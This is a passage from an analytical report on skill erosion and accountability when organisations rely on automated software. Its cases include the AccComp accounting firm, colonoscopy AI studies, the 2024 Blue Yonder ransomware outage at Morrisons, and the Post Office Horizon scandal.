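Unlike a ban, a cap gives workers a reason to keep looking at the software's proposals. Choosing two products out of several dozen also exercises some of the knowledge needed to restock a machine. But it is practice at spotting the worst proposals, and a worker could get good at that without being able to plan a whole machine.

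The trial can't show whether the rules erode workers' planning skills, because its reported outcomes were stock and sales. Running it for years wouldn't help if those were still the only measures. A retailer could find out by keeping some workers under each set of rules for two years, then asking all of them to plan a sample of machines without the software and comparing the results.

The experienced workers may have chosen well because they had once made restocking decisions on their own. If so, workers hired after the algorithm took over may never become as good, and the cap will become less useful as the older staff leave. Bainbridge had a similar fear about automated plants. But the experienced workers may simply have known the buildings and their customers, which new workers would still learn on their rounds.

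### When two cuts are too few

In normal times, a cap of two overrides might rarely prevent a necessary correction. If a machine has 40 products and each proposal has an independent 1% chance of being badly wrong, the chance of more than two bad proposals is less than 1%. But software faults are often correlated. Suppose the forecasting program mistakes a one-off promotion for normal demand and proposes far too much of 12 products in every machine. Workers can correct only two of the 12 in each machine, so across 59,000 machines, 590,000 excessive quantities would go through, even though workers could see that many of them were wrong.

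A cap could also hide the fault from headquarters. If workers with unlimited overrides normally cut 1.5 products per machine and that number jumped to 12, somebody would probably investigate. Under the cap, it could rise only to 2, which might look like an ordinary busy week.

The retailer could let workers report any number of suspicious proposals but still change only two, or it could lift the cap automatically in a city where most workers had reached it. Reports would help only if someone at headquarters read them quickly, knew enough about restocking to recognize a fault, and had the authority to stop the orders. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, a personalized version of their policy raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%, but that addresses everyday performance, not a widespread fault.

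## An accounting firm that forgot the work its software did

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm whose accountants relied on a program for seven years and then could not do the work without it. The case shows more directly than the retail trials do how leaving work to software for years affects people's skills.

The program was ordinary enterprise software, although it was not used for supply chains. Staff entered data, the program applied a set of rules, and someone had to check the result. The program made almost no errors, so p (the chance that a proposal is wrong) was close to zero in the earlier model of when checking is worthwhile. Planning software is still approaching that error rate.

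### Two sets of depreciation

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps accounts for other companies, including energy companies with a lot of equipment. Part of its work is fixed-asset accounting, which spreads the cost of buildings, machines and vehicles over the years a company uses them. The amount charged each year is called depreciation.

In Finland, where AccComp operates, depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from depreciation for tax, and an accountant has to track the difference. In an invented example, a machine costs €100,000. The accounts charge €10,000 of depreciation a year, while the tax rules allow 25% of the remaining value.

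| Year | Depreciation in the accounts | Depreciation for tax | Total difference so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 |
| 2 | €10,000 | €18,750 | €23,750 |
| 3 | €10,000 | €14,063 | €27,813 |

If nobody records the difference for two years, the books are wrong by €23,750 for this machine alone. The law changes often and gives little practical guidance on these entries, so accountants learned the work mostly by doing it.

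### Seven years of correct reports

Until 2008 AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. That year the firm bought a specialised program that calculated the depreciation and produced a report that looked exactly like the tax office's form. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. If the tax office was likely to query an item, the program supplied an answer in advance.

The frequent errors in the reports disappeared. The accountants came to trust the program and began sending its reports to the tax office without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office asked about an unclear item, an accountant whom the researchers call Mary pasted the program's explanation into the reply. Another, Sue, who had worked at the firm for 15 years, saw "no danger" in relying on the program, because it worked.

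The accountants lost little by skipping the checks if the only purpose of checking is to catch errors. But working through a report also keeps an accountant familiar with the rules behind it. The simple model leaves out this benefit, which matters only if the accountant may one day have to work without the program.

### The entries nobody made

In 2015 AccComp's senior managers decided to replace several systems with one, to make the company's software more uniform. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

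The accountants had told management what they wanted from the new system, according to an earlier paper on the case, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues' *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). Management disregarded some of their requests, but the accountants also didn't know everything they needed to ask for. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one of them said. The company left out what people had been calling a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded the differences in depreciation.

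Some months after the change, clients and the tax agency began asking why the figures in AccComp's balance sheets didn't match. Nobody had been recording the differences, and according to the 2018 paper, the entries were missing for two years. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp called in consultants from the old program's vendor, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant thought the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

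The accountants then had to relearn the work. They opened old client files in a version of the program that still ran offline, and exported spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated its figures. They studied its manual and the tax law, and wrote instructions for themselves and future colleagues. AccComp held workshops on example cases and made outside courses compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

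AccComp could therefore reverse much of the loss, but it was fairly lucky. It still had its old files, the vendor was still in business, and Carol, the head of the unit, knew fixed-asset accounting well. A firm without these advantages would have had much more trouble recovering.

### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case as a set of feedback loops. Fixed-asset work is slow and difficult, and an accountant can make it easier in two ways. One is to do it attentively until it becomes familiar, which takes years. The other is to give it to the program, which helps at once. Choosing the program then sets off a further loop:

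1. The accountant relies on the program, and the work becomes easier.
2. Nothing goes wrong, so the accountant stops worrying about it.
3. The accountant pays less attention to how the program calculates, what the law requires and whether the report is right.
4. Without that attention, experienced accountants forget what they knew and new ones never learn it.
5. The task would now be harder to do by hand than before, which is a further reason to rely on the program.

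Suppose a practised accountant needs 10 hours to prepare a client's report by hand and 1 hour with the program. If each year without practice adds 2 hours to the manual time, the program saves 9 hours at first and 23 hours after seven years, even though it hasn't improved. Nobody at the firm would notice, because they would no longer be preparing reports by hand.

Management contributed to a similar feedback loop. The program gave accountants more time for other work, which made the firm more productive. Managers saw no ill effects and had no obvious reason to spend money maintaining a skill that nobody seemed to need. With little pressure from managers, the accountants paid even less attention.

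The evidence is good for most of these steps, since the accountants described trusting the program, ignoring training and forgetting the work. It is weaker for the fifth step. The accountants didn't feel the task getting harder while the program was running, because they weren't doing it. They felt the difficulty only after losing the program, and then pleaded with managers to build its functions into the new system.

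### Why the safeguards failed

AccComp's program had an explanation function that showed how it had arrived at a figure. The accountants rarely used it, because for seven years they had little reason to question the figures. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that the function may even have encouraged reliance on the program, because people knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

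Training had a similar problem. The vendor ran courses, and AccComp held its own sessions on changes in the law. One accountant, Amy, often stopped listening because the changes were already "thought out behind the software". The firm encouraged accountants to attend outside courses but required only one accountant to go, and it never tested anyone's skills.

The person required to go was the firm's appointed expert, who was responsible for keeping everyone else's knowledge up to date. The expert disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterward, so AccComp lost both its software and its best-informed user. Appointing a second expert would have reduced this risk, though both might have left.

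Staff and managers had not noticed the problem earlier because everything they normally looked at was fine. The reports were correct, and neither the tax office nor the auditors had complained. In Athow's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...* (2025), Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, says the program was in a way "too perfect". Carol discovered the gap by asking an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, a question anyone could have asked in the previous seven years. The accountant answered that they came from the program's report.

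AccComp might have avoided most of the damage even without preserving the skill. It planned the change itself, so it could have run both systems side by side for one reporting period and compared the results. The missing entries would probably have shown up as a difference while the company still had the expert and the old program to help explain it.

### How much one firm can show

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues came across the case by accident in November 2016, while interviewing 13 AccComp employees about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the program. By September 2020 the researchers had done 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at the vendor and one at a national association of accounting firms.

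Only four of those people had lost skills themselves, and nobody had tested them before or during the years of automation, so the study depends on what they remembered. They also disliked the new system and wanted the old functions back, which gave them some reason to stress how hard the work had become. The dates are uncertain too, since according to the 2018 paper, the firm used the program for more than a decade, starting in about 2005.

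The researchers checked the accounts against each other and against documents from the vendor. They also showed their model to four professionals at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. Their agreement makes the model more plausible but doesn't test it. A test would compare AccComp with other firms that used the same program and see how many of their accountants could still work without it. The 2018 paper cites mixed evidence from other research. Some studies found that auditors lost knowledge after long use of decision aids, while another found that enterprise software did not reduce employees' skills.

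Planning also differs from accounting in ways that could make skill erosion milder or more severe. A tax report has a more or less correct answer, and an outside authority asks questions about it. If a planner approves an order that is much too large, colleagues may blame unpredictable customers, so a planner's loss of skill could stay hidden longer than an accountant's. But many planners still change a large share of what their software proposes, which gives them at least some practice. The accounting firm's case is therefore most relevant to companies such as Alibaba, where the algorithm's orders became final for some products, and much less relevant to the British manufacturers whose planners changed most of their forecasts.

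### Doctors with the AI switched off

Medicine has the kind of measurements that AccComp lacks. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

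Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Because of a separate trial, the AI was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The comparison covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

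The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, treats this as an early signal, not proof of lasting skill loss. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI or never use it, so other changes that winter could have contributed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, makes a similar objection.

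Workload is one possible explanation. The study included 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI, an increase of 74%. Doctors who were busier or more tired might have found fewer adenomas anyway. The patients had also changed slightly, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Advanced adenomas carry a higher risk of cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

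Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are also unlikely to have lost their ability in three months. They may instead have been looking less carefully. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. Sánchez describes an experiment in which performance fell immediately, before skills could fade. Ten breast-screening readers detected a median of 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% when they used an AI that had missed those cancers.

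A Norwegian trial tested what happened after doctors stopped using AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

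| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did reliably better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Six doctors did worse, five did better and two stayed about the same. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because when researchers measured the Polish doctors' performance without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days.

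The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it much, in which case losing it would have had little effect on them. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

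A third study followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), those who started with high detection rates kept improving in examinations without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. Three years of experience could have hidden some loss, a problem that Pedersen and colleagues also point out. Together, the three studies make it plausible that people look less carefully while they are used to AI help, but they don't establish a lasting loss of skill. None covered a period close to AccComp's seven years, and none removed the human from the task, since the doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout.

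Some of the most serious examples come from aviation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research on the crash of Air France flight 447 that links heavy reliance on cockpit automation to pilots' poorer awareness of their situation and weaker response in a crisis. Studying a crash can show how lost skill might contribute to disaster, but not how much skill pilots in general have lost, because it leaves out the flights on which pilots took over successfully.

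### Testing planners without the software

None of the planning and retail studies described so far measured how well planners could work unaided before and after automation. Fildes and Goodwin returned after 14 years to the pharmaceutical company they had studied, but did not test its forecasters without the software. The fear that automated planning erodes planners' skills is therefore based on evidence from other kinds of work.

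A company could borrow the Polish design by hiding the software's forecast for a random sample of products until the planner has made one. It would later compare both forecasts with actual sales. At five minutes each, 20 forecasts a month would take less than two hours. If a planner's average error rises from 20% to 26% over three years while the software's stays at 18%, the planner has probably got worse. If both errors rise, demand has probably become harder to predict.

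Such a test would also give planners some practice, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. In Athow's interview, Penttinen and a colleague, Joona Ruissalo, suggest workshops on unusual cases, training without automation, audits in which staff must justify the software's output, and regular prompts for employees to do the same. They also recommend explanation functions, even though AccComp's accountants ignored theirs.

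The AccComp case gives the most support to workshops and compulsory courses, because they helped the accountants recover, but it is unknown whether they would have prevented the loss. Written justifications seem weaker, since Mary easily pasted the program's explanations into letters to the tax office. If the software can write a plausible reason for its output, an employee can approve the output and supply the reason without understanding either.

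General training about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. A European professional society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* goes further and sets requirements for maintaining competence. Experts agreed on these requirements through a formal consensus process, which is not evidence that they work.

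No company can keep up every skill its software replaces, and most aren't worth the expense. If losing a program would cost a firm €300,000 when its staff are out of practice, and the chance of this happening in any year is 5%, the firm should be willing to spend up to €15,000 a year on practice that would prevent the whole loss. The 5% is the hard figure to estimate. Penttinen recommends working through scenarios in which a tool suddenly becomes unavailable, and AccComp's experience suggests including scenarios in which the company itself removes the tool.

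Practice on a few products also does not fully prepare planners for losing the software. A planner who forecasts 20 products well each month has kept some judgement about demand, but may still have no way to get stock figures, calculate thousands of orders and send them to suppliers by the end of the day.

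## The Blue Yonder outage of November 2024

On 21 November 2024, several large companies had to work without software of this kind after criminals attacked its supplier, Blue Yonder, with ransomware. Ransomware locks up a company's data so that the attackers can demand payment. The outage tested the fallback of Blue Yonder's customers under real conditions, but it is a much poorer test of their planners' skills because the companies lost data and software at the same time.

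### Who depended on Blue Yonder

Blue Yonder, an American subsidiary of Panasonic, sells software that forecasts demand, places orders, runs warehouses, plans deliveries and schedules staff. Its website listed more than 3,000 customers in 76 countries, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The Grocer, a British trade magazine, named the supermarket chains Asda, Morrisons, Sainsbury's, Tesco and Waitrose as customers, along with 30 makers of consumer goods.

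The attack disabled computers that Blue Yonder ran for some of these customers. In its *Customer Update* (2024), the company reported no suspicious activity in a separate service on Microsoft's public cloud, so a customer's exposure probably depended on where its programs ran. Two days after the attack, Blue Yonder still had no timeline for restoring service. It had restored several customers by 1 December and a "significant majority" by 12 December. It declined to say how many customers the attack had affected, according to ABC News' *Ransomware attack on software supplier disrupts operations for Starbucks and other retailers*.

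The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that the attackers deleted Blue Yonder's backups before locking its data centres, though he gave no source. If he is right, Blue Yonder had already lost its backups when its customers needed their own fallbacks.

Sainsbury's had just finished introducing Blue Yonder's forecasting and store-ordering programs for fresh, frozen and long-life food. It told The Grocer it had contingencies in place, without describing them, and by 26 November it said its service was back. This is weak evidence against the idea that heavy automation made the outage worse, though it is unclear how many of the chain's programs ran on the affected computers.

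Starbucks used Blue Yonder to schedule shifts and record hours at its own stores in the United States and Canada. During the outage, managers turned to pen and paper, according to Heinzl (2024), in *Starbucks is using pens and paper to track pay after vendor hack*. They could still add up hours, but they didn't have the records, so to pay people on time the company paid them for their scheduled hours in the week of the attack. Someone scheduled for 20 hours who picked up an extra six-hour shift would have been paid for 20 hours instead of 26. Claims Journal's *Starbucks Restores Scheduling App Taken Down by Hack to Vendor* (2024) reports that the system came back after nearly three weeks and that Starbucks promised to review everyone's pay.

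Many other customers, including Asda, Waitrose, Gap and Walgreens, said the attack had not affected them. Morrisons had the worst disruption that anyone has described in detail.

### How automated Morrisons was

Staff in Morrisons' stores used to order stock by hand. In a 2017 press release, Blue Yonder announced that its software now ordered 26,000 long-life products for all 491 stores, making over 13 million decisions a day, or about one per product per store. Blue Yonder's case study *Morrisons Puts the Customer at the Heart of Every Decision* (2025) quotes Morrisons' chief executive as saying that automated ordering worked "across all food categories".

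Those documents come from a seller, but Morrisons' *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2018/19* (2019) also states that the company had introduced automated ordering in its stores. None of the three documents gives an override rate. Staff may have kept changing many of the orders, as planners did at other companies.

The program that failed in 2024 was instead a warehouse management system, which records where each case of goods is and tells workers which cases to load for which store. Morrisons said it had lost this system for fresh food and produce, while long-life and frozen food were unaffected, according to Logistics Matters' *Blue Yonder responds to ransomware attack* (2024). The Stack reported that Morrisons also turned to manual ordering. The Grocer reported that the chain used Blue Yonder's forecasting and replenishment mainly for fresh and chilled food, so some ordering may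 well have failed too, but Morrisons mentioned only the warehouses in its statements. The outage therefore mainly tested whether people could move goods without software, and only indirectly whether they could decide how much to order.

### Ten days in the warehouses

Ross Eggleton, Morrisons' director for logistics, supply chain and technology, described the recovery in a LinkedIn post, which appears in Logistics Matters' *Morrisons group director for logistics on the firm’s ransomware comeback* (2024). The failure stopped 21 warehouses at seven sites, with a million cases on the floor and another half a million in suppliers' lorries waiting outside.

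On the first day, Morrisons staff went "back to the 90's" and made picking sheets, lists that tell workers what to collect for each store. On the second day, they got the sites running to schedule again and shared out the available stock among stores. On the third, they counted everything in the depots. Meanwhile, a team was setting up a new copy of the warehouse system on Morrisons' own servers. The first site began using it on day four, and the others followed, one a night. Morrisons also recounted the affected products in all 500 stores because its stock records were no longer reliable.

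Eggleton wrote in a post that the company had "no contingency", while its spokespeople repeatedly mentioned back-up systems. Both may have been describing the same paper process, which staff seem to have put together after the failure. The post also celebrated the recovery, so it is better evidence of what staff did than of how well it worked.

Reports of what reached the shelves differ according to who was speaking:

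| Date | Who reported it | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 22 November | A supplier, to The Grocer | Morrisons had cancelled all its chilled orders for the day |
| 22 November | Morrisons, to wholesale and convenience customers | Availability of some products might fall as low as 60% |
| 25 November | Morrisons, to Bloomberg | Stores were operating "satisfactorily" on back-up systems |
| 2 December | Morrisons, to Cybersecurity Dive | The back-up was "working well", but some stores lacked some products |
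| Christmas period | Some franchise shop owners, to Better Retailing | Availability of 40–50% |
| 29 January | Morrisons' chief executive | Availability had fallen "significantly" and had not fully recovered |

The 60% figure was a warning about certain products, not a measurement. The 40–50% figure comes from shop owners with a grievance, and Better Retailing's *Morrisons Daily supply issues still ongoing* shows that their supply problems predated the attack. Morrisons had promised them more warehouse space and lorries in September. Storms also delayed deliveries. Morrisons did not give a percentage for its own supermarkets in any of these statements.

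The chief executive, Rami Baitiéh, said that the company could not see its stock levels for four days, according to LBC (2025). Two months later, long after the warehouse software was working again, shelf availability was still below its level before the attack, although better than a year earlier.

The damage from the outage can't be isolated in Morrisons' sales figures. Reuters' *UK Retailer Morrisons Reports Stronger Q4 Sales Growth* reports, from industry data, that sales rose by only 0.4% in the 12 weeks to 29 December. But on 23 December a separate failure disrupted the company's loyalty discounts and home deliveries, according to Leonards, in *Learning from failure*. Morrisons later put the cost of the Blue Yonder attack at £37 million in its accounts, Retail Week reported in 2026. The company partly blamed the attack for its pre-tax loss of £926 million that year, but £37 million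 is only 4% of that loss. It is unclear whether the £37 million is before or after insurance.

### Two attacks in 2025

The British retailer Marks & Spencer and the American grocery distributor United Natural Foods (UNFI) had to shut down their own systems after attacks the following year.

Marks & Spencer took core systems offline in spring 2025 to contain an intrusion. Butler and Maclean-Bristol, who advise companies on recovering from such failures, write that the retailer suspended online sales for 46 days but kept its stores open, using manual workarounds for part of the operation. Vox Markets reports that less food was available and that working by hand increased waste and logistics costs. These accounts don't cover how staff decided what each store should receive. The extra waste could have come from poor ordering or from well-chosen food arriving too late to sell.

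In May the company expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and savings. Butler and Maclean-Bristol report that insurance covered £100 million. Sales and profit were growing again in the second half of the financial year, according to BusinessCloud.

UNFI, which supplies Whole Foods, discovered intruders on 5 June 2025, shut down its systems and limited shipments. It looked for short-term solutions with its customers "wherever possible" (Claims Journal, 2025). Its main ordering platform was back within 10 days and most other functions by late June, according to Modern Distribution Management's *UNFI Says Cyberattack Cost is up to $400M in Sales*. In the meantime, many Whole Foods stores had empty shelves.

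UNFI estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales and incurred $65–75 million in costs. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) attributes $20 million of those costs to extra labor, spoilage and the inefficiency of manual work. Staff could evidently fill some orders without the software, but slowly and at high cost.

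### Lost skill, lost data or too much work

A shop may run short during an outage because its planners have forgotten how to order, because they cannot see the stock, or because they have far more orders to place than anyone could handle by hand.

The evidence for lost data is the strongest. Morrisons couldn't see its fresh stock for four days, and even an experienced planner can't order well without knowing whether a store has 5 trays of strawberries or 50. A smaller failure at the British grocery chain Co-op shows the effect of missing data almost in isolation. Co-op's *Forecasting & ORdering*, an undated notice to suppliers of fresh food, explains that a night's sales figures never reached the ordering software. The software therefore counted goods that had been sold as still on the shelves, and ordered 23.6% less than usual on average. If an order equals a target minus the recorded stock,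 as in Alibaba's system, each missing sale makes the order one unit too small.

Co-op's staff knew the orders were too low but let them stand, because generating new ones would have delayed the orders until after midday, which they judged more disruptive. Customers could have found gaps on the shelves that Monday even though nobody at Co-op had lost any skill.

The volume of decisions must matter too. At 10 seconds each, making Morrisons' 13 million daily ordering decisions by hand would take about 36,000 hours a day, or nine full-time people in every store. Those decisions were for long-life products, which the attack didn't affect, and staff who ordered by hand before 2016 presumably didn't consider every product daily. But a company that has since moved those hours to other work can't get them back overnight, however good its planners are. In an anonymous Reddit post quoted by The Stack,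 a logistics worker whose company had lost Blue Yonder's transport software wrote that they had been planning by hand "SO PAINFULLY" for days. The worker could apparently still do the job, but much too slowly, though this is only one post.

None of these accounts measures skill. Morrisons had picking sheets on the first day, so somebody there knew how to make them, but we don't know how many people did. The timing of the recovery doesn't help either, because deliveries would improve once the software returned whichever explanation was right. To detect lost skill, a company would have to test planners with accurate stock figures and a manageable number of products, or compare depots run by people who had worked without the software with depots run by people who never had. The outages are therefore not evidence for or against the kind of skill loss that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found at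 the accounting firm, where staff had the old files and plenty of time but no longer understood the work.

Preserving planners' skills would not have been enough at Morrisons. The paper process had to last only until the company rebuilt its software, and that depended on people who could set up a warehouse system in three days. A cheaper fallback would be to keep a daily copy of stock levels and recent orders where a failure at the supplier wouldn't affect it. Staff could then repeat last Friday's deliveries this Friday. This takes hardly any forecasting skill and might be tolerable for milk or bread for a few days. It would work badly when demand changes quickly, as it does in the weeks before Christmas, when this attack happened.

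### Many customers, one supplier

The attack on Blue Yonder disrupted British supermarkets' deliveries and American baristas' pay on the same day. Sharing a supplier makes simultaneous outages more likely, even if it doesn't make any one company's software less reliable. Suppose five supermarket chains each have a 2% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If their systems fail independently, the chance that two or more have an outage in the same year is about 0.4%. If all five depend on one system with the same 2% risk, the chance that they all fail at once is 2%.

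Each chain's risk is the same in both cases, so no chain has much reason to worry about the difference. Shoppers do, because they normally go to another supermarket when one runs short. Suppliers do too, because they can usually sell to another chain.

The damage in November 2024 was much more limited than in this example. Several of Morrisons' rivals also used Blue Yonder and had no trouble. A list of Blue Yonder's customers is therefore a poor guide to how many would fail together. A regulator or retailer would also need to know which customers shared the same computers and backups.

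Customers of a shared supplier also have to wait for the same engineers. Blue Yonder took three weeks to restore service to most affected customers, while Morrisons got all its sites running in about 10 days by moving to its own servers. But Morrisons apparently still relied on Blue Yonder's program, so a fault in that program could stop its warehouses again.

Retailers would not necessarily be safer if each had its own system. A large software supplier can spend more on security than most of its customers, and the attacks on Marks & Spencer and UNFI did great damage without going through Blue Yonder. A retailer that shares a software supplier may have fewer outages on average, but it is more likely to have them when its competitors do.

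## Who answers for automated decisions: Post Office Horizon and automated trading

Morrisons paid for much of the Blue Yonder outage itself, which gave its managers a strong reason to fix the problem. An organisation has less reason to look for faults in its software if it can make someone else pay for them. For years, the British Post Office made others pay for the faults in Horizon, its branch accounting system. It trusted Horizon despite those faults, whereas the software in most of the other cases was good, or at least improving.

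Horizon calculated how much money each branch should hold; it didn't propose orders or prices. The subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most British post offices, had no right to override the figure.

### How the shortfalls arose

The Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999, and the Japanese computer company Fujitsu supplied and maintained it. The system recorded transactions at the counter and calculated

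expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out.

If a branch opened with £10,000, took in £45,000 and paid out £30,000, Horizon calculated that it should have £25,000. A subpostmaster who counted only £22,000 had a shortfall of £3,000. Someone might have stolen the money or typed a wrong amount, but Horizon could also create a shortfall by recording money that had never arrived. The High Court examined a case from 2015 in which someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't close, so they pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, leaving £24,000 in the accounts that didn't exist.

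Under the older standard contract, subpostmasters were liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded that they pay any shortfall they couldn't explain. Explaining one could require detailed records that Fujitsu held. Subpostmasters could print reports of their own transactions, but they couldn't inspect the program or see its known faults. From 2005, they could either pay a shortfall or accept it as a debt when the accounts fell due. Horizon had no option for disputing a shortfall, so they had to ring a helpline to do that.

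Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, repeatedly rang the Post Office about shortfalls in his accounts. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and he went to court without a lawyer. In 2007 the High Court held that he had to show that the accounts were wrong. He lost, and had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 as well.

### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as unworkable. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. A defendant who produced such evidence could make the prosecution prove that the system was reliable, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the best evidence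 of Horizon's faults, and the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself.

A shortfall reported by a very reliable system can still be weak evidence of theft. Suppose 10,000 branches each settle their accounts 12 times a year, and the software wrongly reports a large shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If 12 subpostmasters a year also steal enough to cause a similar shortfall, an unexplained shortfall is as likely to be a software fault as a theft, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. The presumption is about how computers usually behave, but courts see only the cases where something has already gone wrong.

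In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the rule.

### What the courts and the inquiry found

In 2019 the High Court ruled for more than 500 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates. In its first judgment that year, the court held that the Post Office had to investigate a shortfall fairly before demanding the money. In its second, it found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that faults had created false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

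The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021. It found that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability, had failed to investigate or disclose them properly, and had in effect left defendants to prove that no money was missing. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning most of the remaining convictions.

A public inquiry led by Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. It concluded that Post Office bosses should have known the Horizon system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. At least 59 people contemplated suicide, and Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 killed themselves because of what happened to them.

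The inquiry's first volume covered the human harm and compensation. It left the question of blame open, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. The inquiry is also examining what senior people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew and when, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). Williams (2026) wrote on 8 July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that the other five volumes would appear together and were still "some months" away from being ready. Anyone the report criticises must have a chance to respond before it is published.

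The police are waiting for the inquiry's final report before they recommend any charges, according to the journalist Nick Wallis in *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026). In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment to victims (*Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*, Morning Star, 2026).

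Horizon split accountability among three parties. Subpostmasters bore the consequences of Horizon's figures but often could neither explain nor correct them. Fujitsu could correct the figures and, with enough work, often explain them, but for years it suffered little when they were wrong. The Post Office could drop a demand for payment or order an investigation, but it gained money whenever a subpostmaster paid a false shortfall.

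Many subpostmasters noticed that something was wrong and reported it, but they lacked access to the records and the authority to make anyone act. Skill erosion and complacency among them therefore don't explain the failure, and better training for them would have changed little.

### Amazon's halted orders

A decision can also be hard to challenge when the software works as intended. On a Monday in March 2019, tens of thousands of Amazon's suppliers did not receive their weekly orders, according to advertising and sales agencies that worked with them. Digiday reports that these suppliers typically sold no more than $10 million of goods a year through Amazon. Many made bulky products that are expensive to ship.

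Amazon first told suppliers in an automated reply that the cause was a technical glitch and that orders would resume the following week. This proved correct for some. On Tuesday, Amazon told thousands of others that the change was permanent and that they would do better selling directly to customers through its marketplace. Senior Amazon staff told one agency's founder that there was a new policy they couldn't discuss. Publicly, Amazon said only that it regularly reviewed its relationships with sellers and might make changes to improve selection, value and convenience. Bloomberg later reported that Amazon had resumed many of the orders and linked the pause to a campaign against counterfeit goods.

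It is unclear whether an algorithm chose these suppliers. John Ghiorso, who ran one of the agencies, thought the decision rested mostly on financial data such as revenue and profitability, which a person could have sorted in a spreadsheet. Whether an algorithm or a person chose them hardly mattered to the suppliers. A small manufacturer that had bought materials for the next month's orders needed to know whether to cancel them, but on Monday the only explanation was an automated message that might be false, and these suppliers had no vendor manager to ask.

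Amazon was entitled to stop buying, and there were no criminal charges or debts as there were with Horizon. But like the subpostmasters, the suppliers bore the cost of a decision that nobody would properly explain to them.

### Fashion buyers and the plan for the whole team

Software can also blur responsibility inside a company without anyone intending it. For *The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, Valentine, Pratt and colleagues (2024) studied an online clothing retailer for ten months and returned a year later for another month. One of them worked there as an unpaid program manager. The retailer chose clothes to send each customer and judged its buyers partly by the "keep rate", the share of customers who bought an item after being sent it.

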